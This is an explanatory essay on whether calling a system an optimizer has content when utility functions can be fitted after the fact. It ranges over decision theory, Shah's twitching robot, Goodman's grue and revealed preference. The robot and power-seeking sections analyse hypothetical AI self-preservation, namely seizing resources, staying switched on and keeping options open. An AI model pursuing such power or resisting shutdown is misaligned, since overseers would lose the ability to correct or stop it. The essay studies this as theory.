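# The objection that every process optimizes something: targets built after the fact, and how optimization claims regain content

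## What the objection says

In decision theory, economics, biology and artificial intelligence, optimization means steering toward a target. The target is the set or ranking of outcomes that a system is supposed to be optimizing for. A chess program steers games toward checkmate, a thermostat steers a room toward 20 degrees, and the firm in an economics textbook steers toward the highest profit. Calling something an optimizer is useful because it helps us predict what the system will do. For example, if one route to the target is blocked, the system will probably find another.

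An old objection holds that this definition excludes nothing. After seeing what any system does, an observer can pick a target that the system is bound to have hit, called a post-hoc target. For example, a rock at the foot of a hill has achieved the goal of lying there. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock whose goal is to persuade everyone who looks at it that it is a rock, and asks what makes goals like these meaningless when others are meaningful. If post-hoc targets count, rocks and falling balls optimize as well as anything does, and the word "optimizer" carries no information.

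### Preferences, utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

People usually state the objection using the decision theory terms "outcome", "history" and "policy". An outcome can be the state of the world at one moment or a history, which is the full sequence of states or observations and actions. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation it could meet, including those it never does. In chess, the score sheet of a game records a history, while a player's policy also covers replies to moves that no opponent ever made.

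A preference ordering ranks options from worst to best, with ties allowed. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, a utility function that matches someone's preferences exists exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The numbers show only the order of the options, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 500.

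We have to bring in chance to get utilities whose sizes mean something. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

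In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure succeeds for a person's preferences as a whole. They needed four axioms: completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, plus continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery giving B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

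The theorem allows the utility function to assign any number to any outcome. The function is derived from preferences the agent must already have. Someone who learns that an agent maximizes expected utility learns only that its preferences are consistent, not what it prefers.

### A score for optimization, and how to cheat at it

A ranking also lets us measure how well a system did. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved and dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. The system's optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction, so each extra bit means a target half the size. In the example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system that gets the second best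 of eight outcomes has hit a target covering 2/8 of the possibilities, which gives 2 bits.

A fair coin tossed 20 times can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences. One observer announces beforehand that more heads are better. Another waits for the result, then draws up a ranking that puts the observed sequence above all others.

| Ranking | Result | Sequences at least as good | Score |
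|---|---|---|---|
| More heads are better, announced beforehand | 10 heads | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |
| The same | 15 heads | 21,700 | 5.6 bits |
| The same | 20 heads | 1 | 20 bits |
| Observed sequence first, drawn up afterwards | Any | 1 | 20 bits |

If the ranking is announced beforehand, a fair coin has at most a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of scoring b bits or more, so a score of 15 bits would be a good reason to suspect the coin or the person tossing it. If the ranking is drawn up afterwards, a score of 20 bits is certain whether the coin is fair, weighted or manipulated by the person tossing it, so the score is not evidence for any of these hypotheses.

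Yudkowsky raised the difficulty himself, asking how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. He answered that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is adds length to a description, so attributing a goal is justified only if it shortens the description of later observations by more than that length. In the case of the 20 tosses, singling out one sequence among 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, which is all that the post-hoc ranking saves. An observer who then expects the next 20 tosses to hit the same target will almost certainly be wrong. The goal "more heads are better" takes only a few words to state and applies unchanged to further tosses. Yudkowsky added a second condition, that no equally good description leaves out the goal. If a coin always lands heads, it is enough to say so, and adding that the coin wants to land heads does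 not improve the description.

The score also depends on another adjustable part, the probabilities that would hold without optimization. If a coin's shape alone makes it land heads three times in four, it gives 15 or more heads in about 62% of runs, and the score falls from 5.6 bits to 0.7. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is practically the whole problem. Another considered inferring a rolling ball's utility function from how often it gets stuck in each of several holes, but conceded that scoring the ball against that function "gets a bit circular".

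### The argument and its three versions

The objection can be put as a short argument:

1. For any behaviour, there is some utility function that the behaviour maximizes.
2. Not all behaviour is optimization.
3. Therefore, maximizing some utility function is not enough for optimization.

The argument is valid. If maximizing some utility function were enough for optimization, then by premise 1 all behaviour would be optimization, which contradicts premise 2. The conclusion rules out only the step from "some utility function fits this system" to "this system is an optimizer". It is compatible with there being many real optimizers, and even with every one of them maximizing a utility function.

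One response is to reject premise 2 and accept that rocks optimize too, a view that a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called "panagentism". This view is consistent, but it means that anything that follows from calling a chess program an optimizer must also be true of a table, so very little can follow.

Most of the interest therefore lies in premise 1, and its truth depends on what "behaviour" means.

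If it means a single run, the one history that somebody observed, then the premise is trivially true, because any ranking with that history at the top will do. A constant utility function is even simpler. It gives every outcome the same number, so whatever the system does is as good as anything else it could have done. Abel and colleagues point to a classical result of this kind in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out from a system's behaviour what reward it pursues. The result is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with every system whose outputs one can read as decisions.

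The policy version is more demanding because a single utility function has to fit what the system would do in every situation it could meet. It is still true, provided that utility may depend on the whole history, including actions. The function can then reward each action for being the one the policy prescribes, which is how the twitching robot in the next section maximizes utility. If utility may depend only on part of the history, such as the present state of the world, then for some policies, any function that fits the policy also fits its rivals.

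The third version concerns a full set of pairwise preferences, which records the option the system takes from every pair on a fixed list. Here premise 1 is false. With three options and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of preference, and two of them run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no assignment of numbers can match. As the list grows, the patterns that fit some ranking become very rare. Ten options make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which 3,628,800 correspond to a ranking, or roughly one in ten million. Fitting a utility function over ten fixed options is therefore a test that a random chooser would almost certainly fail.

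The test is even harder to pass when chance is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the economist Maurice Allais in which one of 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 tickets for $2,400 and one ticket for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 when all the other tickets win nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second implies the reverse. People with both preferences are therefore not maximizing the expected value of any utility function over these sums of money.

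The versions differ because a single run shows only that one history occurred and its rivals did not, which cannot reveal circular preferences. To find a circle, an observer has to offer the same option again alongside different alternatives, and has to be justified in calling it the same option. A defender of premise 1 can deny that it is the same. An apple taken when the alternative was a pear would then be a different option from an apple refused when the alternative was a cherry, so no option would ever recur and no preferences would ever conflict. This move, called fine individuation, restores the triviality, and a later section examines its drawbacks. Completeness can become trivial in a similar way. If a preference is nothing more than a choice, the axiom holds automatically wherever the chooser has to pick something. Much of the content of utility theory thus depends on what counts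 as an option and as a preference, which the axioms do not settle.

### Grue, and why a ban on odd targets is hard to write

The obvious remedy is to allow only sensible targets. "More heads are better" is a sensible target, while a ranking with HTTHTHHHTH… at the top looks gerrymandered, because it fits the observed behaviour and matches no category that anyone would recognize independently. A rule against gerrymandered targets would be convenient, but requiring targets to be announced in advance is no substitute. That requirement would also exclude ordinary targets chosen late, as when an observer sees twenty heads in a row and only then says "heads".

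The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard such a rule is to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his example, which concerns induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. For some future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses conflict about the first emerald examined after t, which the grue hypothesis implies will be blue.

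The same record can fit two targets equally well, even if they require different outcomes next. Call a toss "teads" if it is among the first twenty and lands heads, or comes later and lands tails. A coin that lands heads on its first twenty tosses scores 20 bits on both "as many heads as possible" and "as many teads as possible". Nothing in the record favours either target, but toss 21 would have to land heads to add to the first count and tails to add to the second.

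One reply is that "grue" and "teads" are illegitimate because their definitions mention a date or a toss number. Rudolf Carnap proposed roughly this restriction, holding that only purely qualitative predicates support induction. Goodman answered that whether a predicate's definition mentions a time depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" whose definition mentions a time, since it means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Each pair of words can be defined from the other by the same formula, so no test of grammatical form or meaning can separate "green" and "blue" from "grue" and "bleen".

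This also affects the message-length test. The target "as many teads as possible" takes a long description in English but a short one in a language that has the word "teads". A language could even have a one-syllable name for the sequence the coin happened to produce.

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. "Green" is better than "grue" because people have used it, and words with the same extension, in many more past predictions. Applied to targets, this rule would favour temperature, profit and number of offspring over anything that an observer invents for the occasion. The rule is workable, but under it a system that pursued something for which people had no established concept would look exactly like a system with no target.

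Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's argument proves less than it seems to. The argument works only if the two vocabularies are perfectly symmetric, and Norton finds such symmetry only in contrived cases, such as an imaginary world with emeralds and hardly any other facts, or a rewriting of all of science in grue-like terms. In those cases the two descriptions may well be two notations for the same facts, like descriptions of one process from two frames of reference in relativity. If some difference remains, nobody can express it, and missing it is no fault in a theory of induction. In ordinary cases the symmetry fails because there are further facts to appeal to. One of these is presumably what gives emeralds their colour, since nothing in the chemistry of the stones changes at t. Goodman's argument does defeat an account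 of induction that relies only on the tally of past instances and allows any predicate.

That diagnosis also applies rather well to targets. After twenty heads, we can't tell from the record whether a coin is on course for heads or for teads, but we can tell by checking how its weight is distributed or by tossing it again. Abel and colleagues are right that nobody can tell whether a system has a meaningful goal without some commitment beyond its behaviour. They also call the choice of that commitment arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim. Someone who checks how the coin's weight is distributed also goes beyond the record of tosses, but has better grounds for predicting toss 21 than someone who invents a new word.

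## A twitching robot and the utility function built to fit it

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a robot that does nothing but twitch. When commenters asked how it worked, he settled on a random number generator connected to the motors. The robot has no model of the world and never compares outcomes, but Shah showed how to describe it as a perfect maximizer of expected utility.

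Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept sure losses, so very capable agents will look like expected utility maximizers. Some readers inferred that such agents must pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that the robot also looks like an expected utility maximizer, yet has no goals. A later section covers the dispute over that conclusion, but his construction is also a general method for defining targets after the fact.

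### The construction

Suppose we know the robot's whole policy, so that for any history h we know what it would do next. Shah defines a utility for taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

This is an indicator utility function, one that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. The robot collects the utility at every step, and its score is the total. The proof that its policy is optimal takes two lines:

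1. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so no policy can total more than n over n steps.
2. The robot's policy earns 1 at every step, so it totals n.

Neither line depends on what the robot does, so the proof works for any policy that assigns one action to each situation. It also works if the environment involves chance, since line 1 holds whatever happens.

A small case shows what the function looks like. Let the robot twitch left (L) or right (R) at each of three steps, in a world where nothing else happens, so that there are eight possible histories. The policy needs an entry for each situation in which the robot acts: one at the start, two after one twitch and four after two. Suppose someone fills in these seven entries by tossing a coin and gets L at the start, R after L, R after R, L after LL, R after LR, L after RL, and L after RR. The robot therefore twitches left, right, right.

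| History | Utility at each step | Total | Total if a deviation forfeits all later utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| LLR | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRL | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **LRR** | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RLL | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RLR | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RRL | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| RRR | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only LRR gets 3. The robot scores 3 bits, the maximum here, on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power. It would have scored the same however the coin had landed.

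The total alone does not single out the robot's policy. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to fill in seven entries, and 16 of them produce LRR and earn 3, because four of the entries concern situations that never arise on the way to LRR. To separate these 16 policies, we have to require that a policy do as well as possible from every situation, including those it never reaches. Only the robot's policy meets this requirement, since any departure from it loses a point.

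### When the robot can end the game early

Shah noted that others had given the construction before him and linked to an earlier paper. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used it to show that some reward function produces the behaviour people want from an AI system. This function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, the set of histories in which it behaves as intended. If H is not empty, an optimal policy for this reward will produce behaviour from H. They called the example trivial and went on to ask whether a system could learn such a function from a realistic amount of human feedback.

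One of the paper's authors commented on Shah's post that the two versions differ in an important way. Suppose the robot has ten steps, and its policy at step 2 prescribes a twitch that pulls out its own plug. Following the policy earns 2 points before the robot shuts off. A robot that skips the twitch loses one point but stays on. If it then follows the policy for the remaining eight steps, it earns 1 + 0 + 8 = 9, so the policy is no longer optimal for the utility function built to fit it.

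The commenter proposed fixing this by making a deviation forfeit all later utility, as in the last column of the table. Refusing to pull the plug then earns 1 point, and pulling it earns 2. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed a process that never ends, for which either version works.

A drawback of forfeiture is that every action earns zero after one deviation, so the function no longer favours the robot's policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a version that avoids this by using penalties. An action that the policy might take earns 0, and any other action earns −1. No total can exceed 0, and the robot earns exactly 0 whether or not it unplugs itself.

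### A robot that twitches and a robot that wants to twitch

The indicator function gives utility 1 to whatever the robot actually does, so it doesn't represent a desire to twitch. One commenter worried that the robot might seize resources to make sure that nothing ever stopped it from twitching. An agent that maximized its expected number of twitches might do that, since a breakdown would prevent all its future twitches, but Shah's robot would not. Shah answered that if the robot breaks down at noon on Tuesday, it must have been maximizing a function that gave utility 1 to its breaking down at exactly that moment.

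This answer also shows that the function is useless for prediction, since nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply to Shah, compares using the function to explaining an event by saying that a witch did it. The reply also describes two programs for predicting the robot. One prints "twitch" over and over, while the other models the whole world and works out which action would maximize the fitted utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot fails Yudkowsky's description-length test from the previous section.

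If the twitches follow no pattern, the function also becomes enormous, although the robot itself needs only a random number generator. The function needs an entry for every situation, so three steps require seven entries and 300 steps require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

### The constant function

A constant utility function is much easier to construct. If all eight histories have a utility of zero, all 128 policies are optimal, including the robot's. This is the zero-reward solution mentioned in the previous section, from inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng developed around 2000.

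The two functions are trivial for different reasons. The indicator function fits only one pattern of behaviour, but an observer has to know that behaviour before writing the function. The constant function can be announced before anyone has seen the robot, but it excludes nothing. The robot scores the maximum 3 bits of optimization power under the indicator function and 0 bits under the constant function, which ranks all eight histories at least as high as the one that occurred. A rule that optimizers must score above zero would therefore exclude only the constant function, while a rule that targets must be announced in advance would exclude only the indicator function.

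Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour requires some way to exclude both functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a reward function trivial if every policy under consideration gets the same reward under it. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) deals with reward machines, which give rewards according to which of several internal nodes they have reached. The paper calls the inference problem ill-posed because several reward machines could make the same policy optimal. Among machines whose optimal policies produce the same behaviour, it defines the minimal ones as those with the fewest nodes. This preference for small machines counts against indicator functions, since a machine that has to recognize every possible history of random twitches would need a great many nodes.

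### What happens if the robot is really random

So far, coin tosses have fixed the robot's policy in advance. But a robot with a true random number generator tosses a new coin at each step, so its policy does not specify a single action after history h. Shah assumed that it did, and without that assumption the construction does not determine which action should earn the point.

No other utility function can do the job either. Suppose the robot acts once, twitching left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Its expected utility is

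0.7 × U(left) + 0.3 × U(right).

If left and right have different utilities, a robot that always twitches in the direction with the higher utility does better than the 70/30 robot. If the utilities are equal, the 70/30 robot is optimal, but so is a robot with any other probabilities, so no utility function makes the 70/30 robot uniquely optimal.

The same holds over many steps. A policy's expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the histories it can produce. Tossing a coin at each step gives those histories the same probabilities as drawing one deterministic policy from a lottery at the start. The random policy's expected utility is therefore a weighted average of the deterministic policies' expected utilities. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so if the random policy is optimal, so is every deterministic policy the lottery might select. *A Formal Solution to the Grain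 of Truth Problem* (2016) relies on a related general result that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, given finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards and enough discounting of the future.

The penalty version of the construction covers random policies, because it gives 0 to every action the policy might take. But if the robot might twitch either way at every step, no action is penalized, and the indicator function becomes the constant function.

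The premise that every behaviour maximizes some utility function therefore still holds, but we learn very little from it about a truly random robot. Any function that fits the robot fits countless other robots equally well, including one that always twitches left. Writing the actual twitches into the table afterwards would give a unique fit to a single run, but not to the robot's policy.

### Are such utility functions unusual?

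Another reply to Shah is that the robot does maximize a utility function, but a very unusual one. If maximizing most utility functions requires recognizably purposeful behaviour, learning that a system maximizes one would still be informative, despite the exceptions.

Alex Turner and colleagues presented theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021). They studied Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and proved that if the environment has certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power over it. Turner and Tadepalli later summarized the result by saying that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. "Most" is defined by taking any reward function, shuffling its numbers among the outcomes in every possible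 way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each choice.

To see how this works, we can give the three-step robot an off switch. If its first action is L, it permanently cuts its own power. If its first action is R, the power stays on, and each later L flips the left lamp while each later R flips the right one. Both lamps start off. The model still records the robot's choices of L and R after the power is cut, but they have no effect.

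| Utility depends on | Outcomes with power cut | Outcomes with power on | Chance that the best outcome has the power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| All observations and actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that we shuffle the utilities at random, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The lamps can finish both on or both off if the power stays on, and can reach each of these states in two ways, but only one observation is possible once the power is cut. A robot whose utility depends on states or observations will therefore usually do better by keeping its power.

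This advantage disappears once the utility function can depend on actions. A robot without power still has four possible sequences of L and R, as many as a robot with power. For every utility function that favours cutting the power, we can swap the utilities on the two branches and get one that favours keeping it. The two kinds of function are equally numerous, so neither choice is typical.

Turner found the same pattern in 2021 with a much larger example. An agent flips one pixel at a time in a 100-by-100 image for 50 steps. If it flips one particular pixel first, it loses all later control and only one sequence of observations is possible, while another first choice leaves 10¹⁹⁶. If utility depends on observations, at least 10¹⁹⁶ of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 shuffled functions rank keeping control at least as high as losing it. If utility may also depend on actions, there is no tendency either way.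 In *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, Turner concludes that satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over histories that include actions gives no information about how an agent will behave. Where the theorems on seeking power apply, satisfying the axioms is some evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open.

The Beal effect in computer chess is a practical example. If programmers replace a chess program's evaluation of positions with random numbers, the program still plays better when it searches further ahead. A branch with more possible continuations is more likely to contain a very high number, so the program favors positions with many available moves, which tend to be good in chess. A program that looks only one move ahead plays at random.

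Among utility functions that may depend on actions, the robot's is quite ordinary, and the theorems do not show otherwise. If we assign a random number to every complete history, the optimal policy will usually look like random twitching. The robot looks exceptional only if we have already decided that utility must depend on states or observations. There may be good grounds for deciding that, such as the way people trained a system, but they are facts about the particular system. This is close to the position of Shah, who accepted that people would probably build AI systems with goals and denied only that the axioms showed it.

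The counting is also limited because it gives every shuffled function equal weight, whereas designers do not choose a system's objective at random. Shah at first argued that a similar result would hold if simpler functions got more weight, but withdrew the argument after a commenter found a mistake. Turner and Tadepalli also point out that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal, and extend the analysis to such agents.

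### What it costs to leave out actions

Still, the contrast between states and histories identifies a restriction that works. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a strict form of it, in which only the final state has value. If we could also reward earlier steps however we liked, we could again make any policy optimal by rewarding each of its actions so heavily that nothing later could matter.

One commenter on Shah's post built a function like this for a robot that always twitches. The function gives 1 for twitching at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third, and so on. All later twitches together are worth only half as much as the present one, so the robot never gains by skipping a twitch to protect its power supply. The function is short and mentions a natural-sounding goal, but it works only because it rewards actions as they happen.

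Leaving out actions has two drawbacks. The first is that the restriction depends on what we include in a state. Suppose we give the three-step robot a recorder that logs every choice of L or R, even after the power is cut. The final state now contains the whole sequence of choices, so there are eight possible final states instead of three. Four of them have the power on, and the chance in the first row of the table drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The robot's behaviour has not changed, but its indicator function now counts as a utility function over states.

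The other drawback is that some sensible preferences concern actions. Someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what she does as well as the state of the world afterwards. A rule that utility may depend only on final states excludes the twitching robot's target, but it also excludes hers unless the description of the final state includes the fact that she kept her promise.

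## A polite guest, a reluctant traveller and how options are described

Decision theorists faced the promise-keeper's difficulty long before anyone applied it to robots. Sensible people look inconsistent when their options are described coarsely, but if anyone may refine the descriptions at will, any set of choices can be made to look consistent.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket because she thinks it rude to take it. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the first. Her choices break a standard consistency condition that someone who picks an option from a larger menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it.

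An older example, from 1957, has the same structure but doesn't involve manners. A diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frogs' legs. He doesn't want frogs' legs, but he may think that a kitchen offering them can be trusted to cook a steak well.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A polite guest and a guest who tosses a coin could make exactly the same choices, but only the polite guest is following a stable ranking.

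The usual remedy is to describe the options in more detail. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that economists often treat options as things, such as a cup of coffee or a biscuit. People also care whether taking the biscuit would be polite, which is not an intrinsic property of the biscuit. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are separate options, the guest's choices no longer conflict. She prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple.

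Politeness can even make a guest's choices circular. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts another of Sen's cases, in which the host keeps whichever item the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one.

### Maurice, Herb and the emptiness problem

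The philosopher John Broome used a traveller called Maurice to show what follows from this remedy. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay home. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

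These preferences are circular until we split staying at home into two options. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third and staying at home out of cowardice last. Most people would probably accept this as a fair description of what he cares about.

But redescribing options in this way can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no information that would explain this circle, only a dislike of certain shares when particular others are on offer. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, Herb has a consistent ranking, with the first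 at the top and the second at the bottom.

With ten options, only about one in ten million patterns of preference fits a ranking. But under this concession, if each option counts as different for each of its nine possible rivals, every pattern fits. There are then 90 options, and each appears in exactly one of the 45 pairs. Transitivity restricts only comparisons that share an option, and no two of these do.

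Splitting an option only where preferences have turned out to be circular sets a target after the fact. Splitting every option according to the alternatives offered with it is more like using the constant utility function. Both are forms of fine individuation, and allowing preferences over whole histories goes further.

Broome aimed this argument at a view of rationality associated with David Hume. On that view, no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Preferences can be irrational only when they are inconsistent with each other. If unlimited redescription makes every combination of preferences consistent, the Humean has no grounds for calling any preferences irrational.

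### Broome's rule

Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative version allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in this way.

Herb's preferences fail under either version. His only aim is a high return, and a Fiat share pays the same whichever share he turned down, so he has to treat the two kinds of Fiat share as one option or rank them equally. If they are one option, his preferences form a circle again. If he has to rank them equally, he breaks that requirement, because he puts one at the top of his list and the other at the bottom.

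The rule is harder to apply to Maurice. Mamou takes it to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović reads Broome as allowing us to distinguish them if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, since cowardice makes the outcome worse. So we first have to settle whether Maurice would be a coward and whether that matters.

Filipović presses the point with a variant in which Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether that feeling justifies treating the two ways of staying at home as different, we must already know whether it is rational for him to care about feeling silly, which is what the rule was supposed to help us decide.

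Broome's rule saves transitivity by giving up neutrality about aims, since an observer must decide what is worth caring about before testing anyone for consistency. Someone with a sincere but bizarre concern may then be judged inconsistent when she is only unusual. Similarly, a system with an unfamiliar goal would seem to have no target under Goodman's entrenchment rule.

### Asking Maurice

The philosopher James Dreier thought this too restrictive. In *Rational preference* (1996), he hoped to show that decision theory could still serve the Humean view. He proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about how the two are related. If Maurice never noticed the circle, or noticed it but does not care about that relation, his preferences are irrational.

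If he does care, he is committed to a further preference. He ranks "home when the alternative is Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so by transitivity he must rank "home when the alternative is Rome" above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to staying at home is no longer Rome. Dreier called preferences of this kind non-practical and argued that people can discover their own by imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would stay at home if there were nothing cowardly about it. If he would still go climbing, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

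This gives transitivity something to exclude but disconnects it from behaviour. The 90 options in the earlier count form 4,005 pairs, and only 45 of these are choices anyone could face. Those 45 can never conflict, so every possible inconsistency involves at least one of the 3,960 imaginary comparisons. Someone who only watches the agent therefore cannot detect any inconsistency, and the method does not help with a system that cannot answer questions.

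Even if an agent answers honestly, the method may accept preferences it should reject. Filipović points out that Herb could have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier requires. Herb might well say he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, but his circle of actual choices would look no more sensible.

Mamou raises a different problem with a traveller called Mauricette. She makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the option that changes is Rome, because she gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her to compare mountaineering with "home when the alternative is Rome" would test the wrong distinction, and she might fail. Dreier could reply that we should test every such comparison, but then an agent has to consult many imaginary preferences to show that a few real ones are consistent.

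Mamou suggests that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should deal with how to find that description. Filipović objects that Herb finds the rival share highly relevant, so he would still pass. Filipović would rather leave the options coarse and accept that transitivity is not required in every domain.

These philosophers wanted to know which preferences are rational. To find out whether Maurice is steering toward anything, we can ask the easier question of whether the new description predicts choices other than the ones it was introduced to explain. If Maurice dreads being a coward, he will probably also choose a parachute jump over an evening at home. Describing Herb's option as "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" implies nothing about what he will do when the alternative is BMW. This test distinguishes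 the two cases without a theory of what is worth wanting, although it cannot vindicate a preference about a single unrepeatable occasion.

### Purchases that conflict

Economists who study shopping usually decide how to describe the options before looking at the choices. They describe a bundle by how much of each good it contains, and ignore the date and the shopper's mood. If the date were part of the description, Friday's bundle would not have been available on Monday, and no two purchases could conflict.

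A utility function rationalizes a set of purchases if each bundle bought has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded at the time. Even when the descriptions of the options are fixed, saying that some utility function rationalizes the purchases rules out no purchases, because a constant utility function rationalizes every possible set, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

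The remedy is to assume that more is better. Suppose a shopper buys tea and coffee on two occasions:

| Price of tea, coffee | Tea, coffee bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 5 | 4 |

On the first occasion she spent 5 on the bundle with more coffee, when the bundle with more tea would have cost 4. For the same 5 she could have bought the bundle with more tea plus a little extra of both goods. If more is better, she prefers that larger bundle to the one with more tea. She bought the bundle with more coffee instead, so she must like it at least as much as the larger bundle, and therefore strictly prefer it to the one with more tea. By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies that she strictly prefers the bundle with more tea. No utility function that increases with the quantities can fit both purchases.

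The general condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Economists call bundle x revealed preferred to bundle y if the shopper bought x when y cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. Purchases violate GARP if they form a chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The tea and coffee purchases form such a chain with only two bundles, the fewest possible.

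Any shopper who maximizes a strictly increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because a violation would make a bundle's utility greater than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some strictly increasing utility function rationalizes it. That function can always be chosen to be continuous and concave too, so assuming those two properties adds nothing that could be tested against purchases.

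We can see how the construction works by changing the second purchase to 1 tea and 3 coffees, which again costs 5. At the first occasion's prices this bundle would have cost 7, so the shopper could not have afforded it, and the conflict disappears. With t for tea and c for coffee, one function that fits both purchases is

U(t, c) = the smaller of t + 2c − 5 and 2t + c − 4.

The first purchase gets 0, and no bundle affordable at the time gets more, because t + 2c cannot exceed 5. The second gets 1, and again no bundle affordable at the time gets more, because 2t + c cannot exceed 5.

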